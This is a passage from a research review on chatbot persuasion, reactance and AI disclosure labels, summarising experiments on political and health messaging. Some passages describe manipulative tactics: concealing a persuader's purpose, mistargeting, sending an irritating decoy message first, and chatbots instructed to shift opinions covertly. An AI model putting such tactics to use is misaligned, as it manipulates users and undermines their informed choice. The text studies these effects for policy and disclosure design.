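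But correcting a fact is a fairly modest form of persuasion. Someone can accept that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and still support the war, and campaigners usually care more about the support. Guess and Coppock therefore measured attitudes to policies as well as beliefs. They recorded people's views in a first survey, then showed each person arguments for a policy, arguments against it, or neither.

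Their gun control experiment began about ten days after the mass shooting in Orlando in June 2016. A nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans saw either graphs from an invented academic article or no graphs. In the minimum wage experiment, 1,169 people from Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, watched two videos. The death penalty experiment repeated the 1979 study with 686 people, but showed some of them two reports in favour, some two against and others a mixture. These participant numbers include corrections from *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, which fixes several figures in the paper but leaves its conclusions unchanged.

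| Issue | What people saw | What the researchers measured | Shift among supporters | Shift among opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | Evidence in favour | Share who want stricter laws | +1 percentage point | +2 percentage points |
| Gun control | Evidence against | Share who want stricter laws | −7 percentage points | −3 percentage points |
| Minimum wage | Two videos in favour | Preferred hourly minimum | +$1.40 | +$0.60 |
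| Minimum wage | Two videos against | Preferred hourly minimum | −$1.70 | −$0.70 |
| Death penalty | Two reports in favour rather than two against | Support on a 7-point scale | +0.68 | +0.23 |
| Death penalty | Two reports in favour rather than two against | Belief in deterrence on a 7-point scale | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Some of these shifts, including all but one of those on gun control, are too small to distinguish from zero, but they all run in the direction of the evidence. Across the whole paper, 23 of the 24 main estimates do. The exception is a tiny rise, well within the margin of error, in support for a set of gun control policies among people who already favoured gun control and saw evidence against it.

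These averages could hide a minority who moved away from the argument they saw. If that minority were large, answers should have been more spread out among people who saw one-sided arguments than among those who didn't. Guess and Coppock found no reliable sign of this on gun control or the death penalty. On the minimum wage, answers were more spread out in some groups, but that could also happen if everyone moved toward the argument and some moved much further than others.

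In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) extends the argument to 23 survey experiments and finds that opposed groups tend to move in the same direction by about the same amount. After reading arguments for immigration, for example, both supporters and opponents become slightly more favourable to it, so they still disagree about as much as before. This helps explain why the backfire effect seemed believable for so long, since people who see two camps still far apart after a debate may conclude that neither side listened.

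Coppock argues that the older evidence for backfire came from weak research designs. In the 1979 study, for example, every student saw the same mixture of evidence, so the researchers had no comparison group that saw different evidence. They also relied on students' own reports of how their views had changed.

Coppock distinguishes group cues from persuasive information. Group cues, which indicate which side a position belongs to, can push supporters of rival parties in opposite directions. A chatbot that argues for a policy on its merits may therefore persuade people who would turn against the same policy if they learned that the other party supported it. Argyle and colleagues left explicit group cues out of their AI messages. Participants received arguments against their own views on immigration or on teachers expressing political views in class, and their attitudes moved toward the AI's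 position by 2.5 to 4 percentage points on average.

### Identity threat and repeated pressure

People who still expect a large backlash can argue that most survey experiments are too mild to provoke one. A video about the minimum wage doesn't threaten anyone's identity, and participants don't see it again the next day.

Researchers have tested the point about identity fairly well. Guess and Coppock studied gun control just after a mass shooting, when the subject was far from neutral. They also looked separately at people with extreme attitudes, strong party loyalties or a special concern for the issue, and found no backlash in any of these groups.

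Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) combined 20 experiments, with 19,200 participants in total, on messages about the scientific consensus on climate change. Some researchers had thought such messages would provoke reactance among conservatives. On average, the messages moved attitudes slightly in the intended direction. Some conservatives may have moved the other way, but not enough to cancel the gains.

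Conservatives do seem to feel more threatened than liberals by pro-environmental appeals. In the two experiments in *When Visual Communication Backfires* (2025), with 240 and 259 participants, they reported a greater threat to their freedom from each appeal than liberals did. But feeling threatened is different from changing one's mind in the opposite direction, and evidence of threat is much easier to find than evidence of reversal.

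Messages do sometimes backfire. Guess and Coppock cite a 2016 study in which some ways of framing climate change pushed Republicans away from the message. In the earlier work with GPT-3, vitriolic arguments against people's most deeply held positions hardened their attitudes. The evidence supports the claim that insults and certain political frames can turn people against a message, but that disagreement alone usually doesn't. This is a narrower claim than the one that made the backfire effect famous.

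Repeated pressure is harder to rule out as a cause of backlash. Advertisers use the term "wear-out" for the point at which repeating a message stops helping or begins to irritate people. Reactance theory can predict either more or less resistance to repeated messages. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a "reactive spiral", in which a first threat leaves people angry and more sensitive to the next. The spiral requires the first message to provoke reactance and the second to arrive before that reactance fades, so a campaign could reduce the risk by leaving more time between messages.

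But people who repeatedly fail to restore a freedom may give up resisting and accept its loss, which psychologists call learned helplessness. People can also vent their reactance at one message and have less left for the next, which then persuades them more easily. So a campaign could in principle send an irritating message under another name before its real one.

Little direct evidence shows which of these responses prevails in a long political campaign. In 2010 Redlawsk and colleagues proposed that people resist unwelcome information at first and begin to accept it once they have seen enough. Guess and Coppock point out that small doses in that study had no detectable effect in either direction, while large doses moved people toward the information, which is the opposite of wear-out. Guess and Coppock's own participants saw two messages in a row, and two on the same side still moved them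 as intended.

Neither study resembles months of unwanted messages from a campaign. Claude's influence declined in the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, but that doesn't show whether repetition builds reactance, since learning to distrust bad advice is different from resenting pressure. Petrova suggests that small reactions to bossy health messages may accumulate into a general resistance to health advice. This is a plausible conjecture, but the meta-analysis didn't measure it. If reactance limits persuasion much more than the single-session experiments suggest, repetition is the most likely reason.

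### What an AI persuader can do about it

Developers can control much of what provokes reactance, because they can tell a chatbot to avoid commands and insults and apply that instruction in millions of conversations. Lin and colleagues told their chatbots to be positive and respectful, and the chatbots still shifted voters' preferences. In the large British experiments, chatbots were most persuasive when they used facts and evidence, which can be presented without words like "must".

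Health researchers have tested several ways to make a message less threatening. In one experiment, messages about preventing skin cancer provoked less reactance when they offered a choice between sunscreen and protective clothing than when they recommended only one. Ending an exercise message with the reminder that "the choice is yours" made it feel less threatening. But a similar reminder failed in radio advertisements for organ donation, and Rosenberg and colleagues warn that such reminders can be counterproductive when a message is already gentle.

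A chatbot can also change its approach during a conversation if someone sounds annoyed. The best evidence that such adjustments can work comes from psychotherapy. *Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level* combined 13 controlled studies with 1,208 patients and found that highly reactant patients did about 0.79 SD better when therapists were less directive. Those patients had entered treatment, presumably to change something, so the gain for a political chatbot would probably be much smaller.

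Argyle and colleagues tested a related approach in which an AI used motivational interviewing, a counselling method that encourages people to find their own reasons for changing and so avoids provoking them to argue back. Neither this version nor their other interactive one had a clear advantage over a generic message. The AI may have used the method poorly, or a polite chatbot may provoke so little reactance that the method had little to reduce.

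Agreeing with people first can make them less receptive to a message. *Responses to position-disconfirming meta-advice* (2026) describes an experiment with Americans who were for or against advising others to get vaccinated. When researchers paired a message that contradicted participants' position with one that supported it, participants felt less reactance toward the contradictory message. But they also got a weaker impression that other people approved of its advice or followed it, which made them less receptive to it. A chatbot that concedes too much may likewise gain goodwill but become less persuasive.

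Other techniques reduce reactance by making the persuasion harder to notice. Reynolds-Tylus describes this as a common explanation for why stories provoke less resistance than direct arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues also describe "mistargeting", in which a message appears to address someone else. An advertisement that asks "Do you know someone who fights depression?" can reach depressed people without seeming to tell them what to do.

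That advertisement has a benign purpose, but a manipulator could use the same method. Telling people they are free to refuse leaves the persuasion attempt in the open, while hiding its purpose deprives them of a reason to resist. A sponsor that hides its purpose may provoke less anger during the conversation, but it has more to lose if people find out.

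## Whether people resist a chatbot less than a person

Most research on reactance is about messages that people believe come from other people, such as doctors, officials and campaigners. A chatbot could plausibly provoke either less resistance than they do or more.

People may resist a chatbot less than a person because a machine seems to have no ego or status to defend. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, describe several ways this could help it persuade. People respond to machines less strongly as social partners, so a machine's advice should feel less like an attempt to control them. They needn't worry about looking foolish to a machine, since it can't look down on them. Many also assume that computers are neutral, a mental shortcut called the machine heuristic. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with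 large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, add that a chatbot doesn't come across as a Democrat or a Republican. A conservative who would dismiss a liberal canvasser might therefore listen to the same argument from a chatbot.

People may resist a chatbot more than a person because they trust it less. They may put up with pressure from a doctor or a friend who has earned the right to give advice. A chatbot hasn't earned that right, and its users can't easily see what the company or campaign behind it wants. Ballot and colleagues suggest that disappointing experiences with chatbots and news about manipulative ones may also have made people warier.

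Older experiments with machines have had mixed results. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) cites one in which commanding advice about diet provoked more reactance as plain text than from a robot that used non-verbal cues. In another, on sustainability, a machine provoked more reactance when it seemed more like a social being, especially if its language was controlling.

### Why argue with a machine?

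The cleanest way to test the two predictions is to keep the chatbot the same and change only what people believe they are talking to. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes a series of such experiments by Tomaino and Jung. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against whatever view the participant started with. Some participants thought they were talking to an AI, and others thought they were talking to another participant.

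People who thought they were talking to an AI changed their minds more and argued less. They disagreed openly less often, used fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own view. Tomaino and Jung think arguing back protects an opinion because it makes people come up with new reasons for it. For example, someone who defends exercising in the morning by saying it's easier to get motivated then has given themselves another reason to keep doing it.

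Tomaino and Jung propose that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little point in trying with a machine, an explanation that has little to do with threatened freedom. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many thought it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was programmed in.

They tested this explanation by changing participants' motivation or ability to argue back. When they told participants that the AI could be persuaded, people argued with it more and its advantage shrank. Giving participants the goal of persuading their partner had the same effect. When participants received a message they couldn't answer, the AI lost its advantage.

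This is better evidence than a correlation between arguing and not changing one's mind would be. But Tomaino reports the direction of these effects without their size, so we can't tell how much of a chatbot's usual ten-point shift comes from people arguing less. The topics were also mild, since few people care deeply about when others exercise. Someone with strong views on abortion may argue even with an opponent who will never change position.

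If the explanation is right, AI-written leaflets and social media posts don't share the chatbot's advantage, because nobody can argue with them anyway. A chatbot could also lose part of its advantage by acting open-minded, since that invites people to try to change its mind.

Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes a study by Tormala and Lu in which people were more receptive to opposing messages when they thought an AI had written them. Participants considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. This seems to conflict with the result for one-way messages, but they could both be right, because people who are willing to hear an argument don't always go on to accept it.

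### When the human does as well or better

Boissin and colleagues found no significant difference in how well GPT-4o persuaded people who thought they were talking to an AI and people who were told they were talking to an "expert", implying a human. Making the chatbot sound more human didn't matter either. The 955 participants chatted with it for two rounds about a conspiracy theory they believed, or about another belief that most experts reject. Their confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs.

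The data supported a statistical model that ignored both label and tone about 500,000 times more strongly than one that included them. That figure covers label, tone and all their combinations together, so it overstates how certain the result is for the label alone.

The participants' own writing allows a more direct comparison with Tomaino and Jung. People who thought they were talking to an AI used a slightly narrower vocabulary, but not significantly fewer of the connecting words people use to argue. If they argued just as much with the AI, then under Tomaino and Jung's explanation the AI should have no advantage.

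Doubt that the partner was human probably doesn't explain the result. Of those who expected to meet an expert, 45 percent later described their partner in clearly human terms, 21 percent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI made no difference.

Which human the AI is compared with may matter more. Tomaino and Jung compared the AI with another participant, whom people might hope to persuade. An expert who sets out to debunk a belief probably seems about as unlikely to change their mind as a machine, so people would have as little reason to argue. No one has tested this explanation directly, but it would fit both sets of results.

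The topic may matter too. Anyone can think of reasons to exercise in the evening, but few people can rebut detailed evidence about an assassination or a moon landing, however much they want to. When it is mainly facts that persuade people, it should matter less who seems to be presenting them. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that the AI was no longer more persuasive than coached debaters once it wrote as slowly and briefly as they did.

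Ballot and colleagues used almost the same method as Boissin's team and expected the chatbot to be more persuasive when labelled as an AI. Their 554 British and American participants came from a pool of people with negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines, and each described a conspiracy theory about the disease that they believed. The two main groups then discussed their theories with Claude Sonnet 4 for three rounds, while a control group chatted about the fire department. Compared with the control group, confidence in the theory fell by 7.9 points among people who thought they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points among those who thought they were talking to a human.

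| Study | Topic | Supposed human | More persuasive label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomaino and Jung | Everyday opinions | Another participant | AI |
| Boissin and colleagues | Conspiracy theories and other unsupported beliefs | "Expert" | No clear difference |
| Ballot and colleagues | COVID-19 conspiracy theories | Journalist, communication student or trainee social worker | Human |

Participants in Ballot's experiment also felt that the AI threatened their freedom (by 0.26 SD) and their self-image (by 0.24 SD) more than the supposed human did. Both groups reported arguing back in their heads about equally. The largest difference was in neutrality, on which participants rated the AI 0.52 SD lower. In the researchers' analysis, neutrality accounted for 3.9 of the 5.9 points that separated the two labels, while threat to freedom accounted for less than one point, which could have been chance.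 So even where a chatbot did worse than a human, distrust explains the gap better than reactance does. However, participants gave their ratings after the conversation, so some may have called the AI biased because it had failed to convince them.

The supposed human's lead over the AI is probably somewhat inflated. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which left about 180 in the human-label group. They had no reason to exclude similarly suspicious people from the AI-label group, so the human-label group may have been more trusting. The supposed humans also had backstories about training for difficult conversations, which may have made them seem less pushy than a campaigner. The chatbot wrote in a blunter, more human tone under both labels, which may have been more jarring from an AI.

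Other evidence is also mixed. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, published in Tech Policy Press, reports that people changed their beliefs more when they thought AI-written material came from a human expert, while thinking it came from ChatGPT made no difference. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, debaters who believed their opponent was an AI had 37 percent higher odds of moving toward its position. But that is only a correlation, and some may have concluded they were facing an AI because the arguments were so good.

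None of these experiments compared a chatbot with a party canvasser, whom voters on the other side have an obvious reason to distrust. A chatbot's apparent neutrality should help most in that comparison, but a chatbot openly run by a campaign loses much of it. When DiGiuseppe and Robison warned people that ChatGPT was biased against their side, it changed their minds less. They also found it 0.31 SD less persuasive and were less willing to let an AI challenge their political opinions again.

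### Polite chatbots and bossy ones

Wording has more consistent effects than the label does. Cox and colleagues asked 158 Americans to imagine they were about to ignore good advice. In one scenario, they had high blood pressure and planned to eat fast food. In another, they wanted to water their plants with a hosepipe. They told a chatbot their plan, and it tried to talk them out of it in one of three styles.

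The direct chatbot gave orders, such as "You should not use a hosepipe." The polite one suggested that people "might consider" an alternative. The third hesitated and let some criticism slip out before correcting itself, as if by accident. Participants rated its message from 1 to 7:

| Average rating | Direct | Polite | Accidental slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
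| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Grabbed attention or prompted thought | 3.28 | 3.39 | 3.48 |

The direct chatbot made people angrier than the polite one by 0.70 SD. In the wider research on reactance, forceful and mild messages usually differ by about 0.4 SD, so people don't ignore a bossy tone just because it comes from a machine. There was no human for comparison, so this result can't show that chatbots provoke more reactance than humans. The direct messages also gave only instructions, while the polite ones often included a reason. Anger ratings were well below the midpoint of the scale even for the direct chatbot, so most people were at most mildly annoyed.

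Participants found the polite messages unsurprising, and some described them as boring, but they were no less likely to say that these messages had caught their attention or made them think. Boredom would matter more outside a study, where people can close the chat. Cox and colleagues measured only how persuasive the messages seemed in imagined situations, not whether anyone changed their behaviour.

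A less irritating machine isn't always more effective. Cox and colleagues mention a robot that encouraged people to exercise. People found its polite version friendly but sometimes insincere, while the impolite version made them feel more competitive and exercise harder.

### Noticing the attempt and moving anyway

People can also notice that a chatbot is adapting to them and still not resist it. In Rahman, Cowan and Desai's *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), 240 people ranked three pharmaceutical stocks that were about equally good investments, discussed them with an AI, and then ranked them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had chosen in advance, regardless of what the participant preferred.

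The AI matched its way of talking to some participants' personalities and framed the same evidence around other participants' circumstances and values. It did both for a third group and neither for a fourth. Participants noticed both kinds of personalisation, but only the personalised arguments reliably changed their choices. With those arguments, 59 percent of people revised their ranking, compared with 35 percent without them, and the odds of a larger move toward the AI's recommendation roughly doubled.

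People who heard the personalised arguments also reported feeling more influenced, but they didn't rate the AI as noticeably more or less trustworthy, likeable or correct. A study of this size could have missed small differences. People who started further from the AI's recommendation moved more toward it, even though they judged its advice less correct. This is partly because they had further to move, but it also shows that a low opinion of a chatbot's advice doesn't reliably stop people from being influenced by it.

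Reactance theory suggests one reason they didn't resist. They were taking advice on a choice that remained theirs, and had little reason to defend one good stock over another. A voter pressed to abandon a party has more to lose. Personalisation had a large effect on stock rankings, but this may not carry over to politics, since it added only 0.4 points in the large British experiments on political issues.

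These experiments suggest that wording affects resistance to chatbots at least in the same direction as it affects resistance to people. Whether people resist a chatbot less than a person seems to depend on the topic, on which person the chatbot replaces and on whether people consider the chatbot neutral.

It is also unclear whether the usual measure of reactance, which combines anger and negative thoughts, works as well when the persuader is a chatbot. Someone may be annoyed by a chatbot but see no point in arguing with it. They would then look receptive in the transcript, and the only sign of resistance might be that they leave. In Boissin's experiment, at least, the AI label didn't increase dropout. Of those who expected an AI, 43 percent dropped out, compared with 48 percent of those who expected an expert.

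## Telling people it is AI, and telling them what it wants

People can deliberately resist persuasion only if they notice it, and telling them on screen seems the simplest way to help. Lawmakers have mostly chosen AI-identity labels, which state only that a message or conversation partner is an AI. An intent disclosure also states what the operator has told the AI to persuade people of, and how. Identity labels have made little difference to how much AI-written arguments persuade people, but an intent disclosure halved one chatbot's effect.

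### Why motive should matter more than source

The main theory behind such notices is the persuasion knowledge model, which the consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. In this model, people learn over their lives how salespeople, advertisers and politicians try to influence them, and use that knowledge to cope with new attempts. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) gives the example of a telephone salesperson's overly friendly greeting, which puts listeners on guard if they suspect a sales call but otherwise just sounds friendly.

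If the model is right, a notice should work only when it tells people something new about the attempt to persuade them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite research on sponsored Facebook posts to argue that disclosure changes people's responses when they hadn't realised someone was trying to persuade them, but adds little when this was already obvious.

A label that identifies a chatbot as AI doesn't show whether it favors a side, or which one. The label may even reassure people who think of computers as neutral. A warning such as "this chatbot is trying to change your opinion" gives people a reason to look for flaws in its arguments, and may also provoke reactance.

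Decades before chatbots could argue about politics, psychologists tested warnings by telling some people that a persuasive message was coming, giving others the same message without a warning, and comparing their attitudes afterwards. Benoit's 1998 meta-analysis of 12 such studies found a correlation of .18 between warnings and resistance. For groups of equal size, this means that warned people ended up about 0.37 SD further from the message's position. Wood and Quinn pooled 17 studies and found almost the same difference, 0.38 SD. By comparison, the anger caused by forceful wording reduces a message's effect by perhaps 0.1 SD.

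Warnings usually weaken a message without cancelling it. In seven studies that also included a group who received no message, warned people ended up on average 0.21 SD closer to the message's position than that group, though the results varied so much that the true average could be zero. In Fukada's 1986 experiment, warned participants finished 0.54 SD below unwarned ones but 0.85 SD above the no-message group, so the warning removed roughly 40 percent of the message's effect. In a small 1971 experiment, the message backfired, and warned participants finished 0.81 SD further from its position than people who never received it.

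Timing may matter too. In *Temporal delay, type of forewarning, and resistance to influence* (1975), Hass and Grady found that warning people that a speaker meant to persuade them reduced persuasion whether the warning came ten minutes or immediately before the message. Telling people the speaker's topic and position reduced it only if they had time to prepare. Benoit found no such dependence on delay across his 12 studies, so the difference may not be general. If it holds, it favours notices about intent, because a chatbot starts arguing as soon as the user has clicked past the notice.

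To resist a message, a warned person also needs a reason and an opportunity to think. In a 1979 experiment by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, a warning reduced persuasion by 1.32 SD among people the topic affected personally, but by only 0.17 SD among everyone else. The first figure comes from just 41 people, so it is imprecise. In three later experiments by other researchers, warned people resisted strongly, but not when something distracted them between the warning and the message. A notice may therefore have the least effect on people who don't care much about an issue or are busy with something else.

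Warnings can even help the persuader briefly. In 20 studies that measured attitudes after the warning but before the message, people had moved 0.37 SD toward the position they expected to hear. Wood and Quinn think they did so to avoid feeling gullible later, since they couldn't be talked into a view they already held. The shift was larger when people expected to hear from an expert or had read that the message was highly persuasive. A notice that described a chatbot as an outstanding persuader might therefore move people toward the view they expect from it before its first reply. But the shift tends to vanish if no message follows, and it doesn't seem to make the message more effective.

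### Labels on written arguments

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some that a human policy expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

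The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no detectable difference. People who saw the AI label and people who saw no label differed by 0.1 points, with a margin of error of about 1.8. Support rose about one point less with the AI label than with the human label, which could easily be chance. The labels also didn't affect how accurate people found the message or how willing they were to share it. Of the participants who saw a label, 92 percent believed it, so they hadn't just ignored it.

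Among participants who saw no label, 31 percent thought an AI had written the message, 39 percent thought a person had, and the rest weren't sure. The AI label was therefore new information for most readers, but it didn't make them any harder to persuade.

Several features of the experiment favoured the AI. Gallegos and colleagues labelled the model an expert and corrected its factual mistakes by hand. They also chose policies that few people have firm views on, because a label can only reduce persuasion if the message persuades. A bare "AI" label on an argument about abortion might matter more. Older participants did respond less favourably to the AI label than to the human one. The survey ran in July 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

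Other studies have found some loss of persuasiveness. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes research by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators changed people's attitudes about equally, but AI was less effective at changing what people intended to do.

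### Labels on images, news and health advice

Identity labels have more effect on whether people believe a factual claim. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments from 2023 in which 7,579 Americans saw real social media posts containing misleading AI-generated images. In the first experiment, labeling the image as AI-generated lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 SD, and labeling the content as manipulated lowered it by 0.27 SD. In the second, a label that mentioned AI and warned that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 SD.

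The same kind of label weakened images but not policy arguments, perhaps because the two are different kinds of evidence. A photograph persuades people because it seems to record something that happened, and it loses most of that value once they learn that a computer made it up. The quality of an argument for paying student athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it.

Even for images, the plain AI label barely changed how willing people were to share or like a post. People often share things because they are funny or striking, so a false image could spread almost as far with the label as without it.

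AI labels also lower belief in true information. Wittenberg and colleagues describe research by Altay and Gilardi in which people found both true and false headlines less accurate when they were labeled as AI-generated. Readers assumed that the AI had made up the whole story. *The Disclosure Dilemma*, by Long, Oyewole and colleagues, reports that this effect disappeared when the researchers explained that the AI had played only a limited part, such as making the text clearer.

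Long and colleagues found a similar penalty for health advice. In December 2024 they showed 1,500 Americans four posts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on topics such as antibiotics and skin cancer. The posts were genuine and, as far as the researchers knew, made by people, but some participants saw a label saying that an AI had generated or edited them. Participants rated the posts as highly credible without the label, and the label lowered that rating by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale.

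Participants who saw the label also learned less from the posts. Long and colleagues report a 17 percent loss of information, but that figure appears to be the fall in the odds of a correct answer. Participants got about 79 percent of the questions right on average, so a fall of that size would lower the average score by roughly three percentage points, or a quarter of a question out of eight.

More troublingly, a Chinese experiment found that labelling false posts as AI-generated made them more credible. Lin and Zhang, in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, asked 433 people to rate the reliability of eight posts about food safety and disease prevention, all written by GPT-4 in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were accurate, and four repeated rumours that experts had debunked. A random selection carried a red notice stating that the content "was detected as being generated by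 AI". This label also lowered the credibility of true posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

Lin and Zhang suggest that the label made false claims seem objective, because people associate machines with neutrality, but made true explanations seem to lack a human expert's authority. A simpler explanation is that the label made people less sure of their judgement. The researchers had picked true posts that an earlier group rated above 3.5 and false posts that it rated between 1.5 and 2.5. If uncertain readers moved their ratings toward the middle of the scale, true posts would seem less credible and false ones more so. On either explanation, the label made it harder to tell true from false. But the experiment used only four false posts, and Lin and Zhang note that attitudes to AI are more favourable in China than in the West, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

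These studies of images, news and health posts measured belief or credibility, which can change without much effect on persuasion. For example, someone can find a labelled article slightly less trustworthy and still be persuaded by it. Gallegos and colleagues point to earlier research in which people's ratings of a political message didn't reliably predict how much it persuaded them.

### Two notices on the same chatbot

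Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested both kinds of notice on one chatbot. In the last week of July 2026, 1,500 British participants each discussed one of 60 policies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, presented as outreach from a campaign for that policy. The researchers chose issues on which chatbots had been relatively persuasive in the British experiments of 2025, so that there would be a persuasive effect for a notice to reduce.

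A control group saw no notice. The identity-label group saw a card with the EU's official "AI generated" badge, which they couldn't skip for ten seconds, and then a banner above and below the chat. The intent-disclosure group saw the same card with a highlighted warning that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion without telling them. The card also named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions. During the chat, this group's banner read "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". The chatbot had no information about which notice a person had seen, so it couldn't adapt to it.

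Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the control group, 13.1 points with the identity label and 6.3 points with the intent disclosure.

Failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none, so the researchers ran an equivalence test on the identity label. They decided in advance to treat any effect smaller than 3.7 points (0.15 SD) as practically equivalent to no effect, then checked whether their data could rule out anything larger. After adjusting for people's initial views, they estimated the label's effect at 0.06 points, with a plausible range of about two points in either direction. The label might therefore have reduced the shift of nearly thirteen points by a point or two, but probably not by much more.

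The researchers also asked participants about the conversation itself. The table gives the estimated difference between each notice and no notice:

| Measure | Identity label | Intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the policy (0 to 100) | +0.06 | −6.77 |
| Awareness of being persuaded (1 to 7) | −0.14 | +0.57 |
| Arguing back (1 to 7) | +0.15 | +0.64 |
| Feeling that the chatbot was manipulative (1 to 7) | +0.05 | +0.66 |
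| Anger (1 to 7) | +0.02 | +0.15 |
| Warmth toward the chatbot (0 to 100) | +1.35 | −3.67 |

None of the differences for the identity label is large enough to distinguish from zero.

The estimated effect of the intent disclosure was negative on all 60 issues, so the halved effect doesn't seem to come from a few unusual topics. However, the statistical model pulls the estimates toward one another, which makes the effects look more uniform across issues than they are. The reduction was slightly larger when the researchers excluded the 6 percent of participants who had probably used AI to write some of their own text.

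The identity label probably failed partly because it told people what they already knew. At least 98 percent of participants in every group, including the control group, said afterwards that they had talked with an AI. Nearly 30 percent of the control group remembered seeing an AI label that wasn't there.

But this can't be the whole explanation, because most readers in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues did learn something from the label, and the message still persuaded them just as much. Experiments that varied whether people thought they were talking to a human or an AI have also had mixed results. A better explanation for both experiments is that people have little reason to reject an argument because of its origin, and much more reason to reject it because of its purpose.

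### More scrutiny, little anger

In earlier research on reactance, anger and arguing back mattered about equally. But in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, the intent disclosure made people more aware than the identity label did that someone was trying to persuade them (by 0.49 SD). It also raised arguing back by 0.31 SD, but anger by only 0.11 SD, which could be chance. Anger averaged less than 2 on a scale from 1 to 7 in every group.

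The transcripts support what participants reported. About 15 percent of those who had read the instructions used phrases such as "not convinced" or "I doubt", compared with 7 percent of the control group. They also wrote slightly more messages, an average of 3.4 versus 3.0 in the control group. They seem to have kept talking in order to argue, whereas people who resent pressure would presumably want to get away from it.

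Reactance may still have played a small part. The intent disclosure raised anger by 0.15 points compared with the control group, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Participants also reported their anger and arguing back only after they rated the policy a second time. Some may have noticed that they hadn't changed their minds and concluded they must have argued well. The experiment therefore shows that the disclosure reduced persuasion, but can't prove that arguing back was the reason.

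If scrutiny is the main reason, politeness won't protect a campaign, because people who have read a chatbot's instructions will be just as suspicious of it when it is polite. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot provoked almost no anger even without a notice, so there was little anger for softer wording to reduce.

Scrutiny isn't necessarily fair, however. Research on warnings suggests that people who expect a challenge to their views look for reasons to keep them. If participants had become better judges of evidence, weak arguments should have lost more persuasive power than strong ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr didn't vary the quality of the arguments, so their experiment can't show whether this happened. If it didn't, a vaccination service with excellent evidence might lose as much persuasive power by disclosing its intent as a campaign that makes things up.

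### How much protection a notice gives

The remaining 6.3-point shift is about as large as the effect of a 200-word GPT-4o text in the 2025 British experiments. Disclosing the chatbot's intent therefore roughly cancelled its advantage over a short written message, at least among people who kept talking to it.

About 21 percent of participants who saw the disclosure failed to recall it correctly at the end of the survey. In an exploratory analysis, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated that the disclosure reduced persuasion by 8.6 points among participants who registered it. Even those participants probably moved four or five points toward the campaign's position.

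These participants also probably read more of the notice than people who open an app to get something done, because they were being paid to take a survey and couldn't click past the card for ten seconds. But some app users might close the chat as soon as they saw the warning, and the study largely missed this reaction because it required two rounds of conversation.

It isn't clear which part of the disclosure worked, because participants learned the chatbot's goal, its method and its instruction to hide the goal together. The concealment may have alarmed them more than the goal did. An honest campaign wouldn't tell its chatbot to hide its goal, so its notice would be milder and might have less effect. The voter experiments by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues can't settle this, because all participants were told that an AI would try to persuade them, so there was no unwarned group for comparison.

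Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people may get used to intent disclosures and stop reacting to them. Each participant saw only one disclosure, so nobody knows how quickly this would happen. Many people remembered a label that wasn't there, which suggests that people pay little attention to familiar notices. If every shopping assistant and customer service bot carried a warning that it was meant to influence people, a warning about a political chatbot would no longer stand out.

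The most serious problem is that disclosure depends on the operator telling the truth. A foreign influence operation can leave the notice out, and a domestic campaign can describe its chatbot as a neutral information service. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. An audit would have to cover more than the chatbot's written instructions, because these need not mention a second model that picks its most persuasive replies, like the one in the British experiments of 2025.

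A rule that only honest operators follow would burden them and could help dishonest ones, if people start to take a missing notice as a sign that a chatbot has no agenda. Long and colleagues report that participants who saw no label on the CDC posts didn't suspect AI.

Operators who expect to get caught do have some reason to disclose their use of AI. Some participants in the CDC experiment learned only after reading the posts that the agency had supposedly used AI and decided not to mention it. They rated the agency's trustworthiness half a point lower, on a seven-point scale, than people who had seen the label from the start. But the CDC is a well-known public body with a reputation to protect, and an anonymous account has much less to lose.

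### What European law requires

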